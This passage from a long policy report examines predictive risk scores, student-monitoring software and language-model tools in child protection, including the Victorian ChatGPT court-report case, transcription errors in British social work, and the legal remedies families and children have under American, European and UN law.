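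The case ended in December 2024, shortly before trial. In the Institute for Justice's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), the sheriff accepts that visits to the plaintiffs' homes went beyond what the Fourth Amendment allows and interfered with their family life and liberty, but he denies liability. The four plaintiffs received $105,000 in total. The sheriff also promised not to resume a similar program of naming prolific offenders and visiting them repeatedly without suspicion, but the settlement does not mention the list of schoolchildren. The court had found that the written policies were not unconstitutional in themselves, and it never ruled on how deputies applied them.

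In March 2024, the school district reached a different settlement with the Justice Department over discrimination against students with disabilities in discipline, threat assessments and referrals to the police. That settlement does not directly address the sheriff's program either, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *P.A.S.C.O. Coalition Responds to Settlement Agreement*.

### The same records in different hands

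Wisconsin used absences, suspensions and poor results to predict dropout, and Pasco County used them to predict crime. A student wrongly flagged in Wisconsin as likely to drop out might get an unneeded meeting with a counselor, or a teacher who expected less of her. Errors in the Pasco list gave a deputy with the power to arrest a reason to watch a child who had done nothing, and who might be on the list partly because an adult had abused her.

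*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that any system that makes decisions about people by predicting their future should be considered illegitimate until its developer justifies it. Wisconsin would have to show that its label leads to help that works, and after a decade the evidence for that was weak. Pasco County would have needed to show much more, because surveillance can harm a child even when the prediction is right.

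Officials can collect data with good intentions and later use it for something else. The school district in Pasco County had an early warning system, which it used to find students who were struggling academically and tell their parents. The sheriff's office took its school data from that system. A student who skips class because her father beats her mother needs an adult she can talk to, and a school deputy could be that adult. But if he also has to write intelligence reports on what she tells him, she has good reason to keep quiet.

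## Language models in children's case records

Most of the scores described so far come from data that fits in a table, such as past referrals, jail bookings and days absent from school. Child protection agencies also keep many written records, and some of their workers now process these with language models, programs such as ChatGPT that generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Some tools turn the recording of a home visit into notes. Others summarize a long file, draft a court report or search years of notes for signs of danger. Anyone who relies on the resulting text also relies on how the software selected and worded the information, even though these tools can look like ordinary office software because they produce prose instead of a number.

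### What a case file contains

In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) studied 720 families at a large Canadian child welfare agency, whose caseworkers had written 52,748 notes about them. The notes averaged about 250 words each, or some 18,000 words per family. The longest cases had about 30,000 words of notes, which a worker taking over the case would need around two hours to read.

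The notes cover visits, phone calls, emails and what the caseworker saw in the home. Many deal with practical matters, such as trying to reach a parent or arrange an interpreter. A parent's side of a conversation usually appears in the caseworker's words, and the notes can't describe what happened when nobody from the agency was there. Devansh Saxena and colleagues, who analyzed notes from a Wisconsin agency in 2022 and 2023, found that the notes reveal work by caseworkers that other agency data leave out. The notes also showed that parents were closely watched and had little say in decisions. The researchers warned against using such notes in language software, because the software would pick up the notes' gaps and biases.

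Case notes can also serve as evidence in legal proceedings, as *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) points out, so a mistake in one can reach a judge.

### How a summary becomes a judgment

Suppose a language model summarizes a file that describes ten visits. At nine of them the mother was sober and the baby was well, but at the tenth she was drunk and alone with the baby. The model could write "mother has largely maintained her sobriety" or "mother relapsed while alone with her infant". Both are accurate, but a supervisor who reads only the first may close the case, while one who reads only the second may seek removal. A caseworker who writes a summary also has to choose what to emphasize, but she was at the visits and can explain her choice in court.

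Britain's Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides who may not work with children, now attaches an AI-written summary to every referral it receives about an adult. Illingworth (2026) reports in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* that the service handles about 1,200 cases a month this way and has published no accuracy figure. Its caseworkers read the summary before the evidence. The recordings from Douglas County, Colorado, suggest that this order matters, because teams there seldom gave up a view once they had formed it.

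A hotline screener knows that a numerical score came from a computer, but a sentence generated by a language model looks like any other sentence in a case file, so readers may not know that a computer wrote it.

### The court report in Victoria

The best documented failure occurred in Victoria, Australia, where a child protection worker used ChatGPT in about September 2023 to draft a report for the Children's Court on whether a young child needed protection. The parents faced charges over sexual offences, though not against this child, and the court had already removed the child under interim orders. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), published its findings in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024).

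The report first stated that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. It later listed the same doll among the parents' strengths, because they had provided "age-appropriate toys". It also referred to the sexual behavior as "alleged misconduct". Because the doll was real, a check for invented facts would not have caught that the report presented a sign of danger as good care.

The worker's manager reviewed and signed the report. About a week after it went to the court, a lawyer for the department noticed the strange language and the weak risk assessment, and the department replaced the report. OVIC found that the errors had not changed any decision about the child.

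The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the work look more professional, but denied entering personal information. Colleagues said that the worker had typed in clients' names while showing them how to use it. The passages that seemed to come from ChatGPT contained many names, and the regulator doubted that a worker trying to save time would have removed them all and then put them back. It concluded that the worker had probably entered names and sensitive details about the child, both parents and a carer. That information went to OpenAI, the American company that runs ChatGPT. The department could not check what the worker had typed, because its logs recorded only visits to the website.

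The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them. These are only suspected cases, since the reviewers sometimes disagreed and often could not tell generated text from poor work. One suspect passage described a filthy home, with empty pizza boxes, a musty smell and mildew on the bathroom walls. A reader can't tell from the text whether a worker saw these things or the software added them to a brief remark about a messy house, in which case they are false evidence against the parents.

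Nearly 900 of the department's roughly 7,000 employees visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. When the department later asked them for examples of how they used such tools, ten replied.

In September 2024, OVIC found serious breaches of the rules on accurate and secure personal information. It ordered the department to ban child protection staff from using such tools at work, block 15 of them by name, watch for new ones and disable Microsoft 365 Copilot. The blocks had to last from November 5, 2024 to November 5, 2026, unless the department could show that it had made the tools safe enough. The department accepted the breaches but called the case an isolated incident.

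The ban was reasonable because the department could not see what its staff were doing, though it also ruled out uses that might have saved time at little risk. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, and a current one may well avoid the mistake with the doll. But a manager had read and approved the report, so human review alone did not catch the error.

### Time saved and false notes in Britain

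Social workers have good reason to want help with paperwork. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), written for England's Department for Education, cites a survey of 350 social workers. On average, they worked 45 hours a week, including 29 on a computer or doing paperwork and 11 face to face with children and families. If software saved a tenth of the desk time and all of it went to families, the time spent with them would rise by about a quarter. The report cautions that assumptions about how the saved time would be used need closer examination. An employer could instead use the time to give each worker more cases.

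By early 2026, 85 local authorities were using AI transcription in social care, according to the campaign group CARE (2026). The figure comes from a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which interviewed 39 social workers at 17 authorities. Many said the tools saved them time (Local Government Lawyer, *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*). The Institute's Imogen Parker writes in *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026) that the tools could let social workers spend considerably more time with people. The reported time savings are users' impressions, which are weaker evidence than timing the same work with and without the software.

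The software can also catch things that a person misses. *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, by Joung, Nam and colleagues, describes a two-week trial in South Korea in which four social workers who cared for older adults found that a note-taking tool picked up information they had missed in interviews. In a child's case, such a tool might record an important remark that a busy caseworker forgot to write down.

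The same British study found that some tools had put false statements in people's records. One summary wrongly stated that a person had expressed suicidal thoughts. According to Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE, when the sound is poor or nobody speaks for a while, some tools use a language model to fill the gap with likely words (Hilborne, 2026, *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”*). This makes the transcript easier to read but more likely to contain invented text. Some social workers also reported "gibberish", which is less dangerous because readers can see that something went wrong.

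In a family court, a false note of this kind could help to justify taking a child from a parent. The parent may deny having said what the note records, but some tools delete the recording, which would be the best evidence, within 30 days by default, often long before a court hears the case. Lefley points out that the missing recording could also help a parent who falsely denies what they said.

Social workers remain responsible for checking the notes. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* reports the study's finding that they differ widely in how reliable they think the tools are and what checking should involve. A worker who listened again to every hour-long visit could lose more time than the tool had saved. Most will probably check the notes against memory, which works much better on the same afternoon than at the end of a busy week. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social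 workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the study's warning that workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for errors.

In September 2026, a court in Cornwall dealt with a related problem, described in The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026). An independent social worker had used Microsoft's Copilot to help write assessments of three children's parents and relatives, and some of its remarks to the user were still in the text. One described the new version as "more likely to withstand cross-examination". The judge saw no significant issue with using Copilot for transcription, grammar and spelling. The leftover remark suggests that Copilot did more than that, since it had commented on how to separate facts from analysis and avoid overstating the evidence. The remark also suggests that nobody had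 read the final text closely, although courts usually give considerable weight to an independent expert's conclusions.

### Error rates at the Canadian agency

Interviews can reveal serious errors but not how common they are. The Canadian study measured error rates, but for a different task. The agency worried that some families stayed under its supervision for too long. It wanted to know whether software could track their progress toward the goals in their service plans, such as a father learning to control his anger.

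Moon and colleagues ran a small version of Llama 3.1, a model Meta released in 2024, on a local computer so that the notes did not have to leave it. They told it to summarize each note and then decide from the summary whether the note showed the family working on a given goal. One of the researchers also read and hand-labeled all 6,031 notes from 100 cases.

| Length of case | Irrelevant notes wrongly marked as relevant | Relevant notes missed | Marked notes that were relevant |
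|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 26.5% | 13.5% | 79% |
| 146–232 days | 32.4% | 13.5% | 77% |
| 233–387 days | 47.0% | 14.6% | 74% |
| 388–840 days | 38.2% | 13.4% | 65% |

(The last column is the precision, calculated from the study's error rates and its figures for overall agreement.)

In the longest cases, which most interested the agency, about a third of the notes the model marked as relevant had nothing to do with the family's goals. A supervisor who trusted the labels might think a family was making progress and close the case too early. The opposite error could keep a family under supervision after it had done what the agency asked.

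Some mistakes came from vocabulary. If a goal mentioned a "safety plan", the model tended to mark any note about safety. It missed a note about a mother's stay in a psychiatric hospital because it did not link the hospital's initials and a "Form 1", which Ontario doctors use to order a psychiatric assessment, to her mental health goal. The researchers had also removed people's names, so the model could attribute one parent's actions to the other. A larger or newer model would probably make fewer mistakes of the first two kinds, so these rates are not a good guide to the software agencies can buy now.

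Other disagreements would remain no matter how good the model was. In one case, the plan called for the parents to work with a family mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly mediated between them herself. Agency staff could see reasons both for and against counting this as progress on the goal. In long cases, new crises such as a parent's house arrest also made the goals outdated. A drop in the number of notes relevant to the goals could therefore be a useful sign that the family needs a new plan, even if the model mislabels some notes.

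### Finding danger, and tests for racial bias

Fewer studies have tested whether software can find danger in case notes, and most of them are older. In 2019, Brian Perron and colleagues reported that text-mining models' classifications matched those of expert readers more than 90% of the time on whether an investigator's summary described a drug or alcohol problem. The software only had to find something a caseworker had already written down. Predicting what will happen to a child is much harder, and none of the English models of 2020 passed their test, even when social workers' reports were added.

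The main test for racial bias is a 2023 study by Anjalie Field and colleagues, who examined language tools on the notes of an American child protection agency. They found little evidence that using the notes to predict risk would worsen racial disparities. But they found consistent racial unfairness in software that picks out names, and possible unfairness in software that works out whom a word like "she" refers to.

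This is surprising, because picking out names seems much less controversial than predicting risk. But an agency might use software to search a long file for relatives who could take in a child. If the software misses more names in the files of Black families, the agency may overlook an aunt and place the child with strangers. The researchers tested tools older than today's language models, which may be better or worse in this respect. The finding about risk is only partly reassuring, because the agency's records may already be biased.

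### Errors that stay in the file

Researchers can count a risk score's mistakes by comparing it with what happened later, but they can't check a summary this way. Someone has to compare the summary with the recording or the full file and decide what counts as an error, which could be a false statement, an important omission or, as with the doll, a true fact in the wrong place. Because this takes judgment, two careful readers may count different numbers of errors.

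Even rare errors add up over a long case. If one generated note in 200 contained a serious mistake, and mistakes were independent, a family with 73 notes would have about a 31% chance of at least one such note in its file (1 − (199/200)⁷³). A reviewer who checked 20 notes from across the agency would most likely find none and conclude that the tool was safe.

An incorrect statement in a child's case record can affect many later decisions, not just the one at hand as a wrong score does. The next caseworker may copy it into a plan, and another program may include it in a summary. It may also reach the scoring models, since New York's model has used data on caretakers' mental health. By the time the case comes to court, a judge may find the same claim in a visit note, a service plan and an expert's assessment, and mistake it for three pieces of evidence when all three came from one bad recording.

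## What children and parents can challenge in law

Parents who learn of a false note in a court file can dispute it before the judge, but a score that a hotline screener saw is much harder to dispute. Allegheny County does not tell parents their score, and New York does not tell them when its model flags their case. Samant, the ACLU lawyer, knew of no agency that gives the score to families or their lawyers, according to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* Two American lawsuits, one about a baby in Pittsburgh and one about school monitoring in Kansas, show how much the law can help.

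### The Hackneys' case against Allegheny County

Lauren Hackney has a mild intellectual disability, and her husband, Andrew, has borderline intellectual functioning and lasting effects from a stroke. In October 2021, their seven-month-old daughter was refusing her bottle, so they took her to a hospital on their pediatrician's advice. The hospital found that she was dehydrated and malnourished. *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby* (Ward, 2024) describes what happened next, based largely on the couple's complaint. Someone told the state hotline that both parents and an aunt in the home "have intellectual disabilities" and did not seem to understand how often the girl needed food. A caseworker noted that the family fed her two or three times a day. The Hackneys say that Andrew had counted only the times he fed her himself, and that the household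 fed her six to nine times a day. On November 18, the county took her into foster care.

The county had reason to worry because the baby was malnourished. But in February 2023 a doctor diagnosed her with a disorder that can affect taste, and she was still struggling to eat in foster care, according to the Associated Press article *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*.

The Hackneys sued in state court on February 29, 2024. They accuse the county and several caseworkers and supervisors of disability discrimination, conspiracy and due process violations. They say officials gave misleading testimony, ignored court orders and provided no services for the first five months. The county does not comment on pending cases. WPXI's *Couple files lawsuit, alleges CYF took their daughter* says the girl's foster parents had adopted her by then, but Ward reports that a hearing on permanent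 custody was still to come in May.

The case later moved to federal court, where a judge refused to dismiss it, according to a WPXI report relayed in April 2026 by NCCPR (2026), a group that campaigns against needless removals. The refusal means the allegations would support a legal claim if true. The judge has not decided whether they are true, and no later ruling has been reported.

There is little evidence so far about what the score did, although NCCPR writes that an algorithm "also will be on trial". Robin Frank, who represented Andrew Hackney in family court, says a caseworker told the couple, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." If she is right, the caseworker either had seen a score that the county says it hides from caseworkers or was guessing. The county has not disclosed whether the family had a score, and Ward's long account of the complaint does not mention one. Screeners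 would very probably have sent a report of a malnourished baby for investigation whatever the score.

The tool may still have treated disability as a risk. The Associated Press found that at various times it had used diagnoses of schizophrenia and mood disorders, and receipt of Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for people with disabilities. The county dropped some of its health and benefits data in 2018, but it is unclear how much of this information remained in 2021.

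The U.S. Justice Department began asking about the tool in the fall of 2022, according to three unnamed people who spoke to the Associated Press. Frank filed a civil rights complaint for the Hackneys that October, and she filed or helped with complaints for two other families, which involved mental illness and recovery from addiction. She says the department formally opened an investigation in February 2023. The department declined to comment and does not appear to have published any findings. In April 2026, NCCPR did not know whether the investigation was continuing, but doubted it.

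### When a family gains the right to object

The Constitution protects parents most strongly at the end of a case, when a state seeks to terminate their parental rights. The state must first give them notice and a hearing, and the Supreme Court held in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982) that the state must prove its case by "clear and convincing" evidence.

In Pittsburgh, caseworkers can remove a child in an emergency only if they have reasonable, specific evidence that someone has abused the child or that the child is in imminent danger. This rule comes from a federal appeals court decision, *Croft v. Westmoreland County* (1997). In another Pennsylvania county, caseworkers took a newborn after the mother tested positive for a trace of opiates, without checking whether a poppy-seed bagel could explain the result. A judge let the parents' claim go to trial, according to Courthouse News' *Baby-Seizing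 Nightmare Can Go to Trial*. A county that removed a child based on a score alone would probably be in an even weaker position, since a score is not evidence of anything that happened to the child.

But the *Croft* court also said that parents have no constitutional right to be free from child abuse investigations. If the score only helps a screener decide whether to open one, the family has not lost anything that due process protects. The protection begins when an investigator wants to enter the home. In 2021, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled that if the parents refuse entry, the agency needs a court order based on probable cause. A high score should not be enough to show probable cause, because it ranks the family against others and does not describe conditions in the home. Many parents will let the investigator in anyway because they are afraid of looking as if they have something to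 hide.

Federal child welfare law has a similar gap. As a condition of federal grants, states must require investigators to tell people the allegations against them at first contact. States must also let people appeal an official finding of abuse or neglect. Neither rule covers a score or the decision to investigate.

Disability law is more promising because it applies at any stage of a case. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) forbids public agencies to discriminate on the basis of disability in anything they do, and federal guidance from 2015 applies it to child welfare investigations and assessments as well as to removals. Robyn Powell, a law professor quoted by the ABA Journal, argues that the ADA also bars screening criteria that single out people with disabilities. Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's developers, answered that she knew of no child welfare risk assessment, on paper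 or by computer, that ignores parents' mental health and substance use. A practice that common may still be unlawful. An agency may consider a disability that affects a child's safety, but it would have more trouble defending a variable that raises the score of every family with a diagnosis, particularly if the model is almost as accurate without it, as the 2023 audit suggests.

But a family can bring such a claim only if it knows that the variable affected its score, and it may run out of time to do so. Courts in several states, including Pennsylvania, have held that a violation of the ADA is no defense when the state seeks to end parental rights, according to the National Federation of the Blind's *Disability Rights & the Family Regulation System* (2026). *Unaccommodated*, an article in the *California Law Review*, finds that parents with intellectual disabilities are more than three times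 as likely as other parents to lose their rights and have had little success challenging discrimination in family court.

They may then be unable to turn to federal court. Under the Rooker-Feldman doctrine, federal trial courts cannot hear a case in which someone who lost in state court asks them to reject that judgment. In *Kirby v. Allegheny County* (2024), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania relied on the doctrine in refusing to hear a mother's request for an order against the county over the loss of her parental rights, and sent her case back to state court. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed the doctrine in June 2026 in *T. M. v. University of Maryland Medical System Corporation*. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the majority applied it to final judgments of state trial courts as well as those of a state's highest court. Parents can still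 sue over how officials behaved, as the Hackneys are doing, but winning damages would not necessarily bring a child home.

### The students' case against the Lawrence schools

Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence, Kansas, school district on August 1, 2025. According to The Budget (2025), the student newspaper at Lawrence High School, they claim that the district has violated the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches by scanning everyone's school Google accounts around the clock since November 2023 without suspecting anyone in particular. They also claim that reviews by Gaggle's contractors and the removal of students' files violate the First Amendment.

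Several of the students are journalists. According to Schneider's *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (2026), the district had agreed to exempt student journalists from the scanning to protect their reporting, but the students allege that it never did. The allegations in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1213* (2025) include that Gaggle blocked an emailed request for records.

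The district let its $162,000 Gaggle contract lapse in the summer of 2025 and asked the court to dismiss many of the claims, as the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle* reported. It had in fact moved to a similar product, ManagedMethods, without a public announcement. The students added four claims in November, three about public records and one accusing the principal of trying to stop a student from reporting on the lawsuit (The Lawrence Times' *Students allege open records violations in amended lawsuit* (2025)). Judge Kathryn Vratil has ruled as follows:

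| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| August 19, 2025 | Denies an emergency order to protect the student newspaper, because the district has already lifted its ban on covering the case. Postpones a decision on a longer-lasting order. |
| April 2026 | Lets the search and speech claims continue against the district. Drops the school board and two administrators as defendants. Dismisses graduates' requests to stop the monitoring. Finds that the district violated the state's open records law. |
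| June 2026 | Finds that the district did not act in good faith over the records. Orders weekly progress reports. |
| July 2026 | Orders the district to pay about $113,000 in legal fees and costs. |

The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *Memorandum and Order* (2025) contains the first ruling. In April, the judge rejected the argument that changing vendors had ended the dispute, because the district had not otherwise "ceased or altered their challenged behavior" (The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*). Districts therefore can't avoid such a case just by buying the same service elsewhere. But the students have so far won only on records, and the court has not decided whether the monitoring is constitutional. Schneider reported on September 30, 2026, that a jury trial was set for January 2027.

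The district argues that students have no reasonable expectation of privacy on platforms the school owns, that the software only flags files and temporarily quarantines them, and that the Children's Internet Protection Act permits the monitoring and may require it, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents*. The act requires schools that accept certain federal subsidies to filter the internet and monitor minors online. But it also states that it does not require anyone to track an identifiable user, so the claim that it may require the district's monitoring is doubtful.

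The district also says that students could have used Microsoft 365, which it provided without monitoring. This helps show that students had a choice, but it also weakens the safety argument, since a student planning to hurt someone could have used Microsoft 365 too.

### Searches, speech and school records

The Supreme Court's basic rule for school searches, from *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), is that a search must be justified when it begins and reasonable in scope. Ordinarily a school needs grounds to suspect a particular student, but schools run monitoring software without suspecting anyone. The closest precedents in favor of monitoring are decisions from 1995 and 2002 that allowed random drug tests of athletes and of students in other extracurricular activities. Those students had chosen to take part, and the schools did not give the results to the police. By contrast, students need their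 school accounts to do their homework, and Gaggle's alerts can lead to an arrest.

Lower courts have not settled the matter. Cai contrasts *State v. Gaul*, in which a court upheld the scanning of email on a school's servers because students had been told about it, with *R.S. v. Minnewaska*, in which another court recognized a student's privacy in personal social media messages. If the Lawrence jury or a higher court treats scanning as a search, students could challenge it without waiting for an alert or an arrest, which is earlier than parents can bring a challenge in child protection. Such a ruling would be little use against a dropout score like Wisconsin's, because the state calculated it from records it already had.

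The First Amendment may protect students more when they write at home. In *Mahanoy v. B. L.* (2021), the Supreme Court sharply limited schools' power to punish off-campus speech, though it left room for them to deal with threats. A pending Arizona case tests that limit. *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) describes a Marana High School student who was at home, using his school Chromebook to draft an email to a teacher about a bad grade. He typed a joke about shooting up the school, read it aloud to his mother and deleted it. The principal called her within the hour, and the school suspended him. Dunn thinks the student has a strong case, partly because he showed the restraint that schools should want to teach. The district can reply that it warns students it scans their email, but that warning does not obviously cover text that was never sent.

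Parents can also use the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which lets them inspect their child's education records and ask the school to correct anything inaccurate or misleading. If the school refuses, they can have a hearing and add a statement to the file. An alert or dropout score kept under a student's name will probably count as an education record even if nobody has acted on it, so FERPA is one of the few American rules that can apply to a score as soon as it is recorded. But it is better suited to correcting facts than judgments. A parent could correct a wrong count of absences, for instance, but probably could not make the school change a prediction based on the right count.

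FERPA has other weaknesses. Cai explains that schools can share records with a contractor such as Gaggle without parents' consent by treating it as a "school official". The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that families cannot sue under the act, so they depend on the federal government to enforce it. A related law requires parents' written consent before certain surveys or evaluations that reveal sensitive facts about a student, such as psychological problems. The United States (2026) invoked that law in September when it sued the Kansas City, Kansas, schools over a different issue. The law's wording fits a questionnaire much better than it fits software that reads essays for signs of depression, though someone could argue that such software is also an evaluation.

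### European limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, which Americans mostly lack, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article makes exceptions for explicit consent, some contracts, and decisions that national law authorizes with suitable safeguards. The regulation's preamble adds that such decisions should not concern a child, but the preamble only guides interpretation and is not binding.

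In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for agencies to argue that the software only produces a number and a person decides. A German woman had been refused a loan after the credit agency Schufa supplied a low score, and Schufa argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. In a 2025 case about another credit agency, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data led to the result, and that a company cannot refuse to give one simply by calling the method a trade secret.

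Neither case was about children, and applying them to a hotline would depend on how much staff rely on the score. Allegheny's screeners have often overridden high scores, so a court could well find that they made their own decisions. Northampton County's supervisors could close a low-scoring report without reading the file, which looks much more like strong reliance. A court would also have to decide whether an investigation affects a family as seriously as a refused loan. It would probably find that it does, since the investigator can start the process of removing a child.

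Even when Article 22 does not apply, the GDPR requires a legal basis for any use of the data. This requirement stopped Gladsaxe's plan in Denmark before it scored any families.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on others that it lists as "high-risk", including risk management, human oversight and records of how the system works. Its list for education covers admissions, evaluating what students have learned, deciding what level of education they can receive, and detecting cheating in tests. Some of the systems in American schools and agencies would fall outside the list:

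| Use | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Assigning students to schools | Yes |
| Watching for cheating during a test | Yes |
| Predicting dropout so that a counselor can offer help | Not listed; yes if the score decides what education the student can get |
| Scanning students' writing for suicide or violence | Not listed as an education use |
| Deciding who qualifies for essential public services | Yes |
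| Screening child protection referrals | Not listed by name |

The Act's high-risk entry on essential public services could cover some child protection models. One like Hello Baby's, which helps decide which families receive intensive support, might qualify. An investigation, however, is not a service for which a family is eligible. Other entries cover the police and the courts, so a score might become high-risk if a child protection agency passed it to either of them. On the safest reading, the Act does not clearly cover a score used only to open an investigation. If it did, the agency could not avoid the high-risk rules by arguing that the score is only advisory, because the Act's exemption for preparatory tasks does not apply to systems that profile people.

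Since February 2, 2025, EU law has banned schools from using AI to infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a student's face, voice or typing patterns. Under that interpretation, the ban does not cover software that judges a student's mood from the words of an essay.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly harms them, but only if the system is on the high-risk list. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from these duties, but it may have little practical effect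 before December 2027 because it depends on a system being high-risk.

### Children's own rights under the UN convention

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, adopted in 1989, sets out rights specifically for children, while American and European rules mostly protect parents or people in general. It makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in all official actions concerning children. It gives children who can form their own views the right to express them and to be heard, directly or through a representative, in proceedings that affect them. It protects children from arbitrary interference with their privacy, family and home, but also requires governments to protect them from abuse and neglect.

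A government could use the convention to defend a risk score or to condemn it. A score that leads an investigator to a child who is being beaten serves that child's best interests, but one that sends a stranger to question a safe child probably doesn't. The convention sets no limit on how many safe children may be questioned for each abused child found. It is more definite that children should be heard, and none of the screening systems described so far collects the child's views before producing a score.

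In 2021, the UN's Committee on the Rights of the Child issued General Comment 25, which applies the convention to digital technology. The committee says that surveillance of children should not be routine, indiscriminate or carried out without their knowledge. It also says that children in schools and in care should be able to object to surveillance, and that officials should choose the least intrusive method that works. Round-the-clock scanning of every student's account fails most of these tests. A school could answer that it tells students about the scanning and that nothing less intrusive would catch a suicidal message at night.

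The comment is authoritative guidance but not binding law. The United States is the only UN member that has not ratified the convention, so students in Lawrence and children in Pittsburgh cannot rely on it in court.

### Who may act for the child

Children generally cannot sue on their own. In Lawrence, two of the nine plaintiffs were minors when the case began and sued through their parents. A student whose parents approve of the monitoring would have to find another adult willing to sue on her behalf, or wait until she is 18. By then she may be about to graduate, and the April 2026 ruling shows that graduates can no longer ask the court to stop the monitoring.

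FERPA also gives the right to inspect records to the parents until the student turns 18. If an alert contains what a girl wrote about being gay, her parents may be the people she least wants to read it. Under the GDPR, the rights belong to the child, but a parent usually exercises them when the child is young.

In child protection, the conflict between parent and child is more serious because the parent may be the one harming the child. Federal law requires states to provide a guardian ad litem, who represents the child's best interests, in every abuse or neglect case that goes to court. Best interests can differ from wishes, as when a ten-year-old wants to go home to a father who hits him. In contested cases about ending parental rights, Pennsylvania requires a lawyer to represent the child's wishes, and the guardian cannot fill that role if those wishes conflict with the child's best interests.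 An outside group can sometimes help by suing. Carolina Public Press reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by Disability Rights NC, which argues that Moore County, North Carolina, could have found places in the community for children in its care.

These challenges all come after the hotline call has been screened. Nobody represents the child while the screener is looking at a score. If the score is too high, the parents may eventually get a hearing, but if it is too low and the screener closes the referral, no hearing takes place at which anyone could object. The child has little recourse later, either. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the county had received repeated reports that a boy was being abused but left him at home, and when he was four his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution does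 not generally require the state to protect a child from a parent. Some states allow negligence suits in such cases, but immunity rules often block them.

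## Which safeguards have been proposed and what the cases say about them

A baby cannot dispute a risk score, and the adults who might do it for her have interests of their own. Her parents may be the people accused of hurting her. The agency responsible for protecting her also runs the model, so it would have to challenge its own work. Parents have a reason to challenge only scores that are too high, so rights that only they can use do not help correct false negatives.

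Teenagers can sometimes act for themselves. Student journalists in Lawrence, Kansas, campaigned for their exemption from Gaggle's scanning, according to the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University. Younger children need someone to act for them. In ITU's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), UNICEF, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child and other bodies urge governments to guarantee "child-friendly justice" and effective remedies. When a child's rights seem to conflict, as privacy and protection often do, these bodies want officials to follow due process in deciding what is best for the child. They do not specify who would start that process for a child too young to ask.

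### Showing families the score

Samant and colleagues want agencies to let families question the use of a tool in their own case. Aislinn Conrad, a University of Iowa professor who used to investigate child abuse reports, argues that families need to understand why an algorithm flagged them and be able to contest the decision, according to Iowa Now's *Using AI in violence prevention should put survivors first, researcher argues* (2026).

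A useful notice would list the records behind a score and how much each one raised it. This is easy with a model like Allegheny's, which adds up weighted facts. Suppose the software attaches a stranger's jail record, with a weight of 0.7, to a mother whose child has an estimated 20% chance of removal. Deleting the record would halve the odds, lowering the estimate to about 11%. The software could produce such notices at almost no cost, but staff would need time to handle disputes.

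The most serious objection is that a notice could endanger the child. If the agency sent one after closing a referral, a violent father would learn that someone had called the hotline, and he might guess who. A notice could also reveal a relative's psychiatric treatment, because the models use records on several members of a household. An agency could avoid much of this danger by waiting until an investigator contacts the family, when federal law already requires the investigator to explain the allegations. It could show the most sensitive details only to lawyers, although many families have no lawyer until a case reaches court.

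Agencies might also worry that families would game the score if they knew what it counted. Parents cannot undo an old jail stay, but they could avoid drug treatment if they knew that enrolling raised their score. That is a better reason to drop the treatment variable than to hide it. Malicious callers may be a bigger problem, since New York's model counts calls about a child. But secrecy did not protect Katie Valdez from false reports, and a parent in her position who knew that calls counted could ask the agency to exclude the false ones. The worry about gaming is stronger for school software, because students who know which words it searches for can avoid them.

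According to EFF, Allegheny County resisted a judge's request to see a family's score because it did not want the number to influence legal proceedings. EFF takes this as a sign that the scores are too unreliable for a court. The county's reason is more defensible than EFF suggests, since a judge should decide based on what happened in the home. But it does not justify stopping the family's lawyer from checking the score's inputs for mistakes.

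### Someone to speak for the child

Showing parents the score does not help a child whose score is too low. The ITU statement calls on governments to give a public body clear authority to protect children's rights in relation to AI. That body could employ an advocate, independent of the child protection agency, who reviews a random sample of closed referrals and can order a visit.

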